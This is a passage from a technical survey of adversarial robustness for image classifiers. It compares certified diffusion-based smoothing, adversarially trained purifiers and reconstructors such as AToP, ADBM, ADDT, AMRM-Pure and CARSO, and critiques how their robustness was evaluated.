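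In 2024, Huanran Chen and colleagues proposed certified diffusion classifiers, which need no separate classifier because they choose the label under which the diffusion model denoises the image best. According to Li and colleagues, this method, like DensePure and DiffSmooth, requires several times the computation of one-step denoising.

### Certified accuracy at matched radii

The table below gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The one-step diffusion results cover the full test set, and those for DensePure, DiffSmooth and Consistency Purification cover 500 images. Consistency Purification used 10,000 noisy copies per image, and the other diffusion methods used 100,000.

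| Denoiser | Classifier behind it | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specially trained | Ordinary ResNet-110 | 56% | 41% | 28% | 19% |
| One-step diffusion | Off-the-shelf transformer | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| One-step diffusion | Transformer fine-tuned on denoised images | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| DensePure | Off-the-shelf transformer | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
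| DiffSmooth | ResNet-110, SmoothAdv | 72.0% | 62.8% | 51.2% | 41.2% |
| DiffSmooth | ResNet-110, SmoothAdv with extra data | 76.2% | 65.6% | 57.0% | 43.6% |
| Consistency Purification, fine-tuned | Off-the-shelf transformer | 79.4% | 62.4% | 43.8% | 35.4% |

At the two smaller radii, the better diffusion systems are within a few points of one another, which is too close to rank them because they were tested on different images. At the two larger radii, DiffSmooth leads despite using a much weaker classifier, and robust training is the most likely reason.

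On ImageNet, the best DiffSmooth system used BEiT fine-tuned on noisy images, whereas one-step denoising and DensePure used BEiT off the shelf.

| Method | Classifier | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step diffusion | BEiT | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| DensePure | BEiT | 77.8% | 67.0% | 54.6% | 42.2% | 25.8% |
| DiffSmooth | BEiT, trained on noise | 77.2% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 37.6% | 24.8% |
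| DiffSmooth | ResNet-50, SmoothAdv | 59.2% | 48.2% | 39.6% | 31.0% | 22.4% |

DensePure has the highest figures but requires by far the most computation. Zhang and colleagues measured the time to certify one image on a single graphics card. Denoising 100,000 copies of a CIFAR-10 image took 90 seconds, and denoising 10,000 copies of an ImageNet image took 553 seconds. Classifying each copy once added 7 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 11 seconds for ImageNet. DiffSmooth classifies each copy 21 times, which brought the totals to 240 and 776 seconds.

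DensePure calls the diffusion model 400 times per copy, in 40 runs of ten steps each. At the speed that Zhang and colleagues measured, denoising would take about ten hours for one CIFAR-10 image and about 61 hours for one ImageNet image. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slow and report that ten runs of two steps each, which would cut the time by a factor of 20, still give useful certificates.

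DiffSmooth can also save time by denoising fewer copies. With 20,000 copies of each CIFAR-10 image and five classifications per copy, its certified accuracy with SmoothAdv classifiers was still 62.8% at radius 0.5 and was 39.8% at radius 1.0. This setup needs as many classifications as the one-step method with 100,000 copies, but a fifth as many calls to the diffusion model. Even the one-step method is slow for large tests. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy CIFAR-10 copies per second. At that rate, the full test set of 10,000 images, with 100,000 copies of each, takes about two weeks on one GPU.

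### What an l2 radius covers in l-infinity

Most attacks on reconstruction defences use an l-infinity budget, whereas these certificates are for l2. For an image with n colour values, an l2 radius R covers every l-infinity attack up to R/√n. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.5 covers l-infinity changes up to about 2.3/255. The usual budget of 8/255 needs a radius of about 1.74, which is larger than any in the CIFAR-10 table above.

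Zhang and colleagues report results at radius 1.75, just enough to cover 8/255. Certified accuracy at that radius was 6.2% for the one-step method with an ordinary ResNet-110, 23.6% for SmoothAdv without a denoiser, and 27.0% for DiffSmooth with SmoothAdv classifiers, though that last system was only 49.8% accurate on clean images. Adversarially trained models on the RobustBench leaderboard average 53.4% robust accuracy at 8/255, but that is an upper estimate, while the certified figures are lower limits.

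The l2 radius needed to cover a given l∞ budget grows with image size. A 224-by-224 ImageNet image has 150,528 colour values, so the usual l∞ budget of 4/255 needs an l2 radius of about 6.1. With 10,000 noisy copies and σ = 1.0, the certified radius cannot exceed 3.2, even if the classifier gives every copy the same label. That radius covers a change of about 2.1/255 to every colour value. Cohen and colleagues note that higher-resolution images can tolerate more noise before their content disappears. But at σ = 2.0, none of the methods that Shpilevskiy and colleagues tested certified more than 32% of images, even at radius zero.

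A smoothed classifier may withstand larger l-infinity attacks than its certificate covers, but this cannot be proved from the two class probabilities alone. Cohen and colleagues' second theorem rules out any such guarantee for attacks with an l2 norm above R. A larger l-infinity certificate would need more information about the base classifier or a different kind of noise.

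## Experiments that train the reconstructor on adversarial examples

Few smoothing certificates reach the l-infinity budgets that benchmarks use. Researchers who want higher accuracy at those budgets can give up the certificate and train the reconstructor against attacks. Salman and colleagues had already trained a denoiser through a fixed classifier, but they used random noise. The methods below train on adversarial examples, and the evidence for them is their accuracy under particular attacks.

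### Pixels, features or labels

Let f be a classifier whose weights stay fixed and g a reconstructor with weights θ. The training problem is

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f(g(x + δ)), y ) ].

This is Mądry and colleagues' formula with the reconstructor g placed in front of the classifier f, and training updates only g's weights. The gradient of the loss passes back through f into g, so g learns to change the image in whatever way makes f give the correct label.

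The older approach trains g to return an image close to the clean one, for example by minimising ‖g(x + δ) − x‖². Because adversarial perturbations are designed to be small, a reconstructor that returns the attacked image unchanged does well on this measure. An image with a large pixel error can still be classified correctly. Liu and Wei found that diffusion purifiers move attacked images farther from the clean originals, yet these purifiers restore many correct labels.

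The classifier's loss doesn't require g's output to look like a real image, so a large enough reconstructor could itself learn to recognise the object and add a pattern that pushes f towards that label. The whole system would then be one big adversarially trained network and, like other such networks, would probably be weak against attacks that were not in the training data. Most of the methods below therefore also reward faithful or realistic reconstructions.

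*A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2020) compares images by their features instead. Its Neural Representation Purifier uses a VGG network, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, only to compute these features, which are the values in one of the network's middle layers. The training attack adds random noise to an image, then pushes the features as far as possible from those of the clean image within an l-infinity budget. The purifier learns to restore the clean image's values. Its loss is the sum of the feature distance (weight 1), a pixel distance (weight 0.01) and a GAN-style realism term (weight 0.005). Removing the pixel term made the defence slightly worse, while removing the feature term kept training from converging to anything useful.

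The method needs no labels, so Naseer and colleagues could train one purifier on 25,000 unlabelled photographs and use it for classification, object detection and segmentation. They tested it mainly on attacks computed against other networks, with perturbations of up to 16/255. The strongest of these attacks succeeded 31.9% of the time against the purifier and between 74.5% and 84.9% against seven earlier input-processing defences. In another test, the attacker knew the training method, trained a substitute purifier and applied BPDA to it, with success rates between 16% and 30%. This attacker never had the real purifier's weights, so the test provides little evidence about white-box robustness.

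### Fine-tuning through a frozen classifier

Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, damage the input at random and then repair it with a generative model whose training loss includes the label. The mildest version blanks out small square patches (4 by 4 pixels on CIFAR-10) covering about a quarter of the image. A stronger version adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 before masking. The strongest makes four noisy copies, masks a different part of each, and assembles the output entirely from pixels that the model filled in.

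The reconstructor starts with weights from ordinary training. Lin and colleagues then fine-tune it on adversarial examples with the loss

original loss + 0.1 × classification loss.

The original loss for Lin and colleagues' GAN contains a realism term and the average pixel difference between output and input. As they write it, the pixel term compares the output with the attacked image, not the clean one. Only the classification term therefore directly penalises a reconstruction that keeps a harmful perturbation, and the reconstructor may leave part of the perturbation in place as long as the label is correct. To save time, they train on single-step FGSM attacks.

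Under AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised robust accuracy from 59.57% to 72.85% for the GAN and from 44.73% to 59.18% for an autoencoder. The gains on CIFAR-100 were much smaller, from 38.89% to 43.55% for the GAN and from 38.48% to 40.23% for the autoencoder. Lin and colleagues tested on 512 images, so each score has a standard error of about two points. The CIFAR-10 gains are far too large to be sampling error, but the autoencoder's gain on CIFAR-100 could be, as could the GAN's CIFAR-10 lead over DiffPure, which scored 70.64% in the same comparison.

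### Overfitting to the training attack

An ablation with a smaller classifier shows what the reconstructor learns from single-step attacks. All attacks in the table have a budget of 8/255.

| Damage before repair | Fine-tuned | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | No | 93.4% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.1% |
| Masking | Yes | 93.4% | 92.0% | 36.7% | 39.5% | 87.9% |
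| Noise and masking | No | 84.2% | 55.1% | 70.9% | 68.0% | 87.7% |
| Noise and masking | Yes | 90.0% | 89.8% | 84.6% | 84.4% | 88.9% |

With masking alone, the fine-tuned reconstructor was 91.99% accurate against FGSM, almost as good as on clean images, but only about 40% accurate against PGD. It had largely learned to undo FGSM, the attack it was trained on. The Carlini–Wagner attack barely lowered accuracy, even though it takes many steps, as PGD does. Its perturbations are only just large enough to work, so masking and reconstruction may disrupt them.

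Adding noise seems to prevent the overfitting, but the results in the table suggest that the attacks were unreliable. Before fine-tuning, the version with noise was 55.1% accurate under one step of FGSM and 68.0% accurate under 1,000 steps of PGD. Athalye and colleagues list a one-step attack outperforming an iterative one as a sign of a broken attack. Accuracy was even higher under the Carlini–Wagner attack than on clean images. Lin and colleagues used BPDA with the identity function in these tests, which is a poor approximation of a model that removes heavy noise and fills in missing patches.

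Lin and colleagues also ran 20-step PGD with gradients averaged over random draws, using l2 attacks of size 1. The version with noise and masking was 63.1% accurate without fine-tuning and 68.8% with it. Clean accuracy rose by about the same amount, from 84.2% to 90.0%, so some of the benefit may come from repairing noise and missing patches better, which would help with or without an attack. This can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning on clean images gave the best clean accuracy and fine-tuning on adversarial ones gave the best robust accuracy.

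### Training diffusion models without the full reverse process

Lin and colleagues tried AToP on a diffusion model but gave up because it took too long. Generating 1,000 images and fine-tuning on them took 144 minutes, compared with 62 seconds for the GAN. The diffusion model has to run many reverse steps before the classifier can produce a loss, and the gradient then has to be backpropagated through all of them.

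Two later methods avoid this by using the model's one-step estimate of the clean image during training. They also use the classifier's loss only to determine the perturbation, then train the diffusion model with an ordinary squared error to reconstruct the clean image from the perturbed one.

The Adversarial Diffusion Bridge Model, from Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, starts from a mismatch in DiffPure. DiffPure's diffusion model learned to denoise clean images with noise added, and at test time it receives attacked images with noise added. ADBM trains the model on images of the form

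√ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · noise + cₜ · δ,

where ᾱₜ sets the noise level at step t, as in the previous section. At the noisiest step, where purification begins, cₜ equals √ᾱₜ, so the perturbation is present in the same proportion as the image. It falls to zero at the final step. The network learns to predict the noise plus a share of δ, and each reverse step then removes some of both.

Li and colleagues find δ by running three steps of PGD on the classifier's loss. They pick one time step and one noise draw for each training update and keep them fixed while computing the attack, so they don't have to average over many draws. Fine-tuning takes 30,000 updates, about a tenth as many as the original training.

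They also prove that, with a single reverse step, the expected squared distance between the purified and clean images is at most a constant times the training loss. Unlike Nie and colleagues' bound for DiffPure, this bound does not include the full size of the attack. However, the loss may be larger on a new attack than during training, and it can't reach zero in practice because the exact noise can't be recovered from a noisy image.

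On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues attacked the whole system with 200 steps of PGD, averaging each gradient over 20 noise draws. With perturbations of up to 8/255, ADBM was 47.7% accurate, compared with 42.2% for DiffPure with the same classifier. Clean accuracy was about the same, at 91.9% versus 92.5%. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, both methods stayed within about three points of their clean accuracy under three black-box attacks and one attack transferred from an undefended model. Training therefore made little difference against attackers without access to the defence.

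In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that diffusion purifiers lose most of their robustness when the attacker knows every random draw. They concluded that the randomness mostly keeps attackers from finding the best attack direction, and that the models are poor at removing perturbations. They therefore proposed Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training (ADDT) to improve the removal.

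Diffusion models are designed to remove Gaussian noise, and adversarial perturbations are not Gaussian. Liu and colleagues therefore replace a perturbation's values with Gaussian draws arranged in the same rank order. If the perturbation is (0.03, −0.02, 0.01) and the draws are 0.4, 1.1 and −0.7, the result is (1.1, −0.7, 0.4). They mix this with fresh noise so that the adversarial part makes up at most 9% of the total variance. Fine-tuning without the replacement made the model much worse at generating images. On a standard measure, where lower is better, the model scored 3.2 before fine-tuning, 5.2 after fine-tuning with the replacement, and 13.6 after fine-tuning without it.

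With DiffPure's diffusion model, ADDT raised robust accuracy on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images from 55.96% to 62.11% under 20 steps of PGD with ten noise draws. Under a stronger attack, with 200 steps and 20 draws, it raised accuracy from 48.93% to 55.76%. ADDT also improved accuracy against the attacker who knows every random draw. This is some of the best evidence for training the reconstructor, because the defence can't benefit from unpredictable gradients in that test.

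Both methods work only if the classifier is used to choose the perturbations. When Li and colleagues left the classifier out of the training attack, average accuracy over three norms fell from 53.5% to 50.1%, close to DiffPure's 49.1%. Liu and colleagues started with a diffusion model that had 47.27% robust accuracy and compared the effects of fine-tuning it on several kinds of image. Clean images left accuracy unchanged, images with perturbations chosen to maximise pixel error lowered it to 46.97%, and images with perturbations chosen to fool the classifier raised it to 51.46%. Pixel similarity can therefore work as a training target if the perturbations are chosen to fool the classifier.

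### Training a guide instead of the diffusion model

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, leave the diffusion model untouched and train a second classifier, h, to steer it. The guide's loss is

L(h(x), y) + 6 · max over δ of D( h(x), h(x + δ) ),

where D measures how far apart two outputs are. The first term rewards correct labels on clean images, and the second makes the guide's output stable under attack. During purification, each reverse step moves the image in a direction that depends on the guide's label prediction and on how closely its output for the current image matches its output for the input. Training never runs the reverse process, which makes it far cheaper than AToP would be.

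An ordinary guide can reduce robustness. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, the 2022 guided diffusion method, which pulls the purified image towards the input, had a clean accuracy of 93.5%. Its robust accuracy was 24.1%, compared with 46.8% for DiffPure, which has no guide. If the input has been attacked, pulling the purified image towards it is likely to restore the adversarial perturbation.

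With the robust guide, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 78.12% under AutoAttack with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier. Lin and colleagues measured 64.06% with the same classifier under Lee and Kim's evaluation protocol for diffusion purifiers, which is based on PGD with gradients averaged over noise draws. The best result under this protocol was 66.41%, with the larger WideResNet-70-16. The PGD test also used more noise than the AutoAttack test (100 diffusion steps instead of 70), but this is unlikely to explain the drop, since Li and colleagues found that more noise makes DiffPure more robust.

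With the smaller classifier, the guide still raised accuracy under the stronger attack from 46.84% for DiffPure to 64.06%. But the best adversarially trained classifier of that size scored 66.01% without reconstruction. The guide is also an adversarially trained classifier, so much of the gain may come from its ability to recognise attacked images. Lin and colleagues do not report the guide's accuracy when it classifies images alone, which would help to settle this.

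### AMRM-Pure: searching for an image that is easy to complete

A masked autoencoder hides some patches of an image and predicts them from the visible ones. Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, found that small perturbations make these predictions much worse, because the model starts to rely on unrelated patches. Their defence changes the input step by step to lower the prediction error:

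x ← clip( x − λ · sign ∇R(x) ),

where R is the error on the hidden patches, λ is the step size and the clipping limits the total change. This is PGD used for defence. They built one version on a standard masked autoencoder and another on MaskDiT, a diffusion model trained with masked patches.

To fine-tune the reconstructor, Dou and colleagues first generate adversarial examples against the whole system, both reconstructor and classifier, and then adjust the reconstructor's weights to lower the classifier's loss on those examples. As they describe it, the examples target the model before fine-tuning and stay fixed as the weights change. Mądry and colleagues instead recompute them for every batch, which makes it harder for a model to learn only one fixed set of perturbations.

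On 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, fine-tuning raised robust accuracy from 40.53% to 45.15% for the masked autoencoder and from 50.57% to 62.13% for MaskDiT. Clean accuracy also rose, to 90.09% and 93.11% respectively. The attack was the same as for ADBM, with 200 steps and 20 draws. When MaskDiT instead purified images as DiffPure does, by adding noise and then removing it, robust accuracy was 42.99% before fine-tuning and 47.57% after. Fine-tuning MaskDiT therefore added 11.6 points with the search and 4.6 points without it.

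MaskDiT's gain also depends heavily on the number of diffusion time steps. Fine-tuning changed robust accuracy from 49.27% to 49.22% with 15 steps, and raised it by 0.9 points with 20 steps, 11.6 with 25 and 6.5 with 30. The main results use 25 steps, which gave the largest gain. A real improvement in the reconstructor should not appear so suddenly, and a longer computation can also make the attack harder to optimise. Dou and colleagues also report two different scores, 75.50% and 69.57%, for the same setting of l2 attacks of size 1 with WideResNet-70-16.

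They also tested their defence against an attack designed for it, which looks for perturbations that fool the classifier while keeping R low, so that the search has little to correct. This attack worked less well than ordinary PGD. The fine-tuned MaskDiT system's score still depends heavily on the attack. It was 85.41% under BPDA, 75.83% under AutoAttack and 62.13% under PGD with the full gradient. AToP's 72.85% was measured under AutoAttack, so it can't be compared with ADBM's 47.7% or ADDT's 55.76%.

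### How much training adds

The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after adversarial training of the reconstructor or its guide. All the figures come from PGD attacks that average gradients over noise draws. The classifiers and attack details differ between rows, so the change within a row is more informative than the differences between rows.

| Method | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2 | l2 budget |
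|---|---|---|---|
| ADBM | 42.2% to 47.7% | 60.8% to 63.3% | 1.0 |
| ADDT, with DiffPure's model | 48.9% to 55.8% | 75.8% to 76.7% | 0.5 |
| Robust guide | 51.1% to 66.4% | 83.0% to 85.9% | 0.5 |
| AMRM-Pure, masked autoencoder | 40.5% to 45.2% | 53.5% to 60.7% | 1.0 |
| AMRM-Pure, MaskDiT | 50.6% to 62.1% | 64.5% to 73.6% | 1.0 |

The row for the guide compares it with plain DiffPure. ADDT's l2 figures come from the weaker attack, with 20 steps and ten draws.

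ADBM and AMRM-Pure were trained only on l-infinity attacks, so their results in the l2 column measure robustness to an unseen attack type. Both also improved against l2 attacks, though ADBM's gain was less than half its l-infinity gain. Under l1 attacks of size 12, ADBM improved from 44.3% to 49.6%. The spatial attack, which bends the image, is a harder test because it does not limit the change to any pixel. Against it, the robust guide scored 59.4%, AToP 56.4% and DiffPure 55.0%. AToP's 1.4-point lead over DiffPure is within sampling error.

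Training the reconstructor thus seems to avoid the worst failure of adversarially trained classifiers, which is low accuracy under types of attack they weren't trained on. Li and colleagues tested one such classifier that was 70.7% accurate under l-infinity attacks but only 29.0% under l2 attacks and 8.5% under l1 attacks. The diffusion models had already learned to remove noise in every direction before they were trained on adversarial examples, and fine-tuning apparently preserved this ability. However, they are less accurate under l-infinity attacks, the usual target of adversarial training. ADBM's 47.7% is 23 points below the classifier's score, though the classifier was tested with AutoAttack and ADBM with PGD.

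Results on larger images are mixed. On ImageNet at 4/255, under the stronger attack, ADDT raised accuracy from 35.31% to 35.83%, a difference of about five images out of 1,024. Liu and colleagues suggest that ADDT needs a larger model and more data. Fine-tuning MaskDiT raised accuracy from 32.29% to 36.87%. The robust guide produced a larger gain, reaching 45.90% against DiffPure's 38.71%, but its clean accuracy was almost three points lower.

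A reconstructor fine-tuned with one classifier is more useful if it can protect others without further training. Li and colleagues found that an ADBM model trained with one classifier protected two others about as well as models trained for them. The fine-tuned MaskDiT transferred less well, scoring 62.13% with the classifier used in training, 58.37% with a larger one and 54.22% with a ResNet-50.

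Diffusion models also still take a lot of compute to run and to test. ADBM can run with less, since a single reverse step gave 45.7% robust accuracy at 8/255, two points less than five steps. Testing is harder to speed up, because a strong attack has to differentiate through the defence thousands of times for each image. Liu and colleagues needed about seven days on eight GPUs to attack 1,024 ImageNet images.

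## Experiments that pair reconstruction with an adversarially trained classifier

Trained reconstructors such as AToP, from Lin and colleagues, usually protect an ordinary classifier with no robustness of its own. A defender can easily swap in an adversarially trained classifier, which should withstand some of the perturbation the reconstructor leaves. When Athalye and colleagues tried this with PixelDefend in 2018, the combination gave no benefit against an adaptive attack. Later papers report gains from one point to more than 30, but the largest gains come from the least trustworthy tests.

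### Adding a purifier to a robust classifier

*AID-Purifier* (Hwang, Lee and Rhee, 2021) uses a detector to purify inputs. The detector is a small network, D, attached to two layers of a classifier with fixed weights and trained to estimate the probability that the input is adversarial. At test time, the defence changes the image step by step to lower that probability. Dou and colleagues later used a similar method to lower the prediction error of a masked autoencoder.

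On CIFAR-10, AID-Purifier takes ten steps of size 2/255 and keeps every colour value within 8/255 of the input. The steps have to pass through images that are only partly adversarial, so Hwang and colleagues train D on random mixtures of clean and attacked images. Training took 15 minutes, compared with about 18 hours for PixelDefend, and purifying an image took 0.6 seconds, compared with 41.

The experiments put several purifiers in front of an ordinary classifier and three adversarially trained ones. The three were trained with Mądry and colleagues' method; TRADES, a variant that balances clean accuracy against robustness in its loss; and vertex mixup, which uses images between the clean image and an exaggerated version of the attacked one. Each figure below is the lowest CIFAR-10 accuracy across four attacks, three of them with an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

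| Purifier | Ordinary | Mądry and colleagues | TRADES | Vertex mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 51.6% | 55.3% | 46.4% |
| Defense-GAN | 11.7% | 18.3% | 18.0% | 17.6% |
| PixelDefend | 29.4% | 54.8% | 56.7% | 51.8% |
| AID-Purifier | 1.4% | 52.7% | 56.1% | 49.1% |
| PixelDefend and AID-Purifier | 35.8% | 55.1% | 57.2% | 53.3% |

AID-Purifier alone raised the robust classifiers' accuracy under attack by 0.7 to 2.7 points and changed their clean accuracy by less than a point. Defense-GAN greatly reduced accuracy, probably because its generator cannot reproduce CIFAR-10 images well enough for a classifier to recognise them. Naseer and colleagues' purifier lowered the accuracy under attack of the classifier trained by Mądry and colleagues' method from 51.6% to 44.0%, but raised that of the vertex mixup classifier from 46.4% to 53.0%.

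The gains on SVHN, the house-number dataset, look much larger. AID-Purifier raised the accuracy under attack of the classifier trained with Mądry and colleagues' method from 22.6% to 49.9%. But it also raised accuracy on clean images from 67.4% to 89.2%, even though clean images contain no adversarial perturbation to remove. The classifier was probably poorly trained, and the purifier seems to have compensated for that.

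These attacks appear to have targeted the classifier without its purifier. In the table, PixelDefend with an ordinary classifier has 29.4% accuracy, whereas BPDA reduced it to 9% at almost the same budget. Hwang and colleagues also tried an attacker who knows about D and looks for images that fool the classifier while keeping D's loss low. Purification still helped in every case they tested, but this attack does not differentiate through the purification steps, so it is weaker than an attack on the whole system.

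In *LightPure*, Khalili, Bright and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea with a mobile-device purifier that adds noise to the image and then removes it in one pass through a GAN generator. Placing the purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier gave slightly higher robust accuracy and slightly lower clean accuracy than either defence alone. The attacker had no access to the purifier's gradients, so even this small gain may be overstated.

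Stacking the two defences helps far less than it would if their failures were independent. In the table, the classifier trained by Mądry and colleagues' method fails on 48.4% of attacked images, and PixelDefend with an ordinary classifier fails on 70.6%. If these failures were independent, both defences would fail on 34.1% of images, and a pair that failed only on those would be 65.9% accurate, compared with the measured 54.8%.

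Part of the overlap comes from the images, since a clear photograph can be classified correctly under either defence and an ambiguous one may be misclassified under both. Another part comes from the perturbations. An attack on an ordinary classifier tends to look like noise, which a reconstructor removes fairly well. An adversarially trained classifier is already robust to much of that noise, so the attacker has to add faint features of another class. These features are closer to those in natural images, and Liu and Wei's analysis suggests that purifiers fail to remove them. The defences' drawbacks do not overlap in the same way, since reconstruction discards detail and adversarial training has usually already reduced the classifier's accuracy on clean images.

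### The Robust Manifold Defense

*The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) uses a generator to find new training examples for the classifier. It starts with a simple defence that reconstructs the input as Defense-GAN does, but rejects any input at least τ away from its reconstruction. The paper presents this defence only to break it.

As the section on projection explained, this rule keeps the reconstructions of a clean image and its attacked version within 2τ + ε of each other if the system accepts both. An attack can therefore change the label only if the generator can produce two images that close together with different labels. Jalal and colleagues search for such pairs directly:

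maximise L( f(G(z)), f(G(z′)) ) over latent codes z and z′, with ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2τ + ε.

They call this the overpowered attack because the attacker chooses both images and, in effect, what the defender's search returns. If the true maximum were small, the defence would be safe no matter how badly its search performed. Gradient methods cannot prove that the maximum is small, because they may miss the worst pair.

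A successful search for pairs does not prove that the defence fails, either. The two images may not be close to any real photograph, and the defender's search may return different images. Jalal and colleagues ran the attack on a classifier that labels celebrity photographs by gender. Of the pairs it produced, 93% were close enough to each other to count, and 57% of those received different labels. The two images often differed in small but meaningful ways, such as a trace of facial hair or slightly wider eyes. Yet none of the pairs changed the label given by the complete defence, because its search did not recover the intended codes exactly. They also write that the attack reduces the defence's accuracy to 0%, which is hard to reconcile with this result unless the claim assumes a perfect search.

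Jalal and colleagues broke Defense-GAN under ordinary test conditions, where the attacker starts from a test image and looks for a generated image within the attack budget that the classifier gets wrong. Athalye and colleagues' first attempt failed because the defender's search often misses such images. Jalal and colleagues therefore added random shifts to the generated image and averaged the loss over 100 of them, so that the attack still works if the search returns a nearby image. Accuracy on MNIST fell to 3%, compared with 55% under BPDA. It fell to 5% with the shorter search that Samangouei and colleagues had used, whose results vary more from run to run. The budget, as Jalal and colleagues write the constraint, is an l2 distance of about 4.0, which is large for MNIST.

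The same pairs can serve as training data. Suppose that every real image lies within η of something the generator can produce. An attacked version then lies within η + ε of the generator's range, so a real image and its attacked version correspond to two generated images at most 2(η + ε) apart. The proposed training problem is

min over θ of μ · max L( f(G(z)), f(G(z′)) ) + (1 − μ) · average of L( f(x), y ),

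where the maximum covers all pairs within that distance and μ sets the balance between the two terms. The attacker searches over short latent codes instead of whole images, which should make the inner problem easier. Jalal and colleagues argue that a classifier that is stable on generated images is also stable near real ones. This follows if the classifier receives reconstructions. If it receives the original images, it could still behave differently on a real image and on the generated image nearest to it.

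They used few pairs, because too many made the classifier overfit to the generator's flaws, and it could end up guessing at random. For MNIST, they started with a classifier trained by Mądry and colleagues' method to resist l2 attacks of size 1.5. They found 50 pairs, took one small training step to bring the two outputs in each pair closer together, ran five more epochs of ordinary adversarial training, and repeated this about ten times. The table gives accuracy on the MNIST test set under 100 steps of PGD. The attack targets the classifier directly, so the generator helps only during training.

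| l2 budget | Mądry and colleagues | TRADES | With generated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.9% | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| 2.5 | 75.9% | 68.9% | 95.2% |

Jalal and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the gain at 1.5. Ordinary adversarial training eventually reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images but stayed near 90% on the test images. The generated pairs do not come from the training images, so they may move the classifier away from a solution that overfits them.

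The result at 2.5 is harder to believe. With the larger budget, the other two classifiers lost 14 and 23 points, but this one lost only about one, although it too was trained against attacks of size 1.5. Either it generalises remarkably well to larger attacks, or PGD was not working properly against it. A gradient-free attack, or a test with no limit on the budget, could have shown which, but Jalal and colleagues report only PGD.

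On the celebrity photographs, the attack found pairs with different labels 22% of the time after training, down from 57%. The method needs a good generator, because a poor one makes η large and forces the classifier to give the same label to images that are really different.

### How CARSO works

CARSO, from *Blending adversarial training and representation-conditional purification via aggregation improves adversarial robustness* (2023), uses the robust classifier twice, both to guide the reconstruction and to label the result. It classifies an image in five steps:

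1. Pass the input through an adversarially trained classifier and record the values in 26 of its layers.
2. Compress these values to a list of 512 numbers with small convolutional networks (768 numbers for larger images).
3. Give the list to the decoder of a variational autoencoder, along with a random code, and obtain an image. Do this eight times with different codes.
4. Classify all eight images with the same classifier.
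5. Combine the eight sets of scores into one label.

The decoder receives only the classifier's internal values, not the image. The idea is that an attack's effect grows from layer to layer, so the perturbation may be easier to recognise from the full set of internal values than from the input alone. The input determines all those values, so they contain no new information, and an attacker who controls the input also controls them.

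The defender attacks the classifier, records its internal values on the attacked images, and trains the decoder to reconstruct the clean originals from those values. The attacks are an even mixture of FGSM and PGD at 4/255 and 8/255. In early experiments with digits and clothing images, a decoder trained only on PGD remained vulnerable to FGSM and to weaker attacks, and its accuracy on clean images was poor. Each batch therefore also includes clean images. Attacked images make up half of each batch on CIFAR-10, 15% on CIFAR-100 and 1% on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

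The last step uses an unusual vote. Let l be the score that the classifier gives a class for one reconstruction. CARSO calculates eˡ for each of the eight reconstructions and adds the results to get a total S for that class. The final probability of class i is

Pᵢ = exp(Sᵢ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The scores therefore go through two exponentials. Here is an example with three reconstructions and two classes.

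| Case | Cat scores | Dog scores | Average score, cat and dog | CARSO's total, cat and dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 3.0 and 1.0 | 60.3 and 8.2 |
| One cat score lowered | 3, 3, −10 | 1, 1, 1 | −1.3 and 1.0 | 40.2 and 8.2 |
| One dog score raised | 3, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 5 | 3.0 and 2.3 | 60.3 and 153.8 |

Lowering one cat score changes the answer to dog if the system averages scores, but not under CARSO's vote. A very low score adds almost nothing to CARSO's total, but it cannot subtract from it. Raising one dog score changes CARSO's answer to dog, while averaging still gives cat. The CARSO paper argues that dividing by Z dampens this second kind of attack, but Z is the same for every class, so dividing by it cannot change which class is chosen.

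### What CARSO's scores are worth

The tests used an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and a version of AutoAttack for randomised defences. This version runs 100 steps with each of two losses and averages every gradient over 20 draws. "Alone" means the same adversarially trained classifier without the decoder.

| Dataset | Clean, alone | Clean, CARSO | Robust, alone | Robust, CARSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
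| CIFAR-10 | 92.16% | 86.86% | 67.73% | 76.13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.85% | 68.06% | 39.18% | 66.65% |
| TinyImageNet | 65.19% | 56.32% | 31.30% | 53.56% |

CARSO lost between 5 and 9 points of clean accuracy and gained 8 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 27 on CIFAR-100 and 22 on TinyImageNet. These would be unusually large improvements. The attack lowered CARSO's accuracy by only 1.4 points on CIFAR-100, where it lowered the accuracy of the classifier alone by almost 35, and by 2.8 points on TinyImageNet. It lowered CARSO's accuracy most on CIFAR-10, the easiest of the three datasets, although attacks usually do more damage on harder datasets.

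An experiment in the CARSO paper gives the best reason for doubt. Replacing the system's own vote with an average of the eight sets of scores changed clean accuracy by at most 0.02 points, but reduced robust accuracy from 76.13% to 0.86% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.65% to 4.36% on CIFAR-100. Averaging probabilities gave almost the same result. The paper concludes that the vote is central to the defence.

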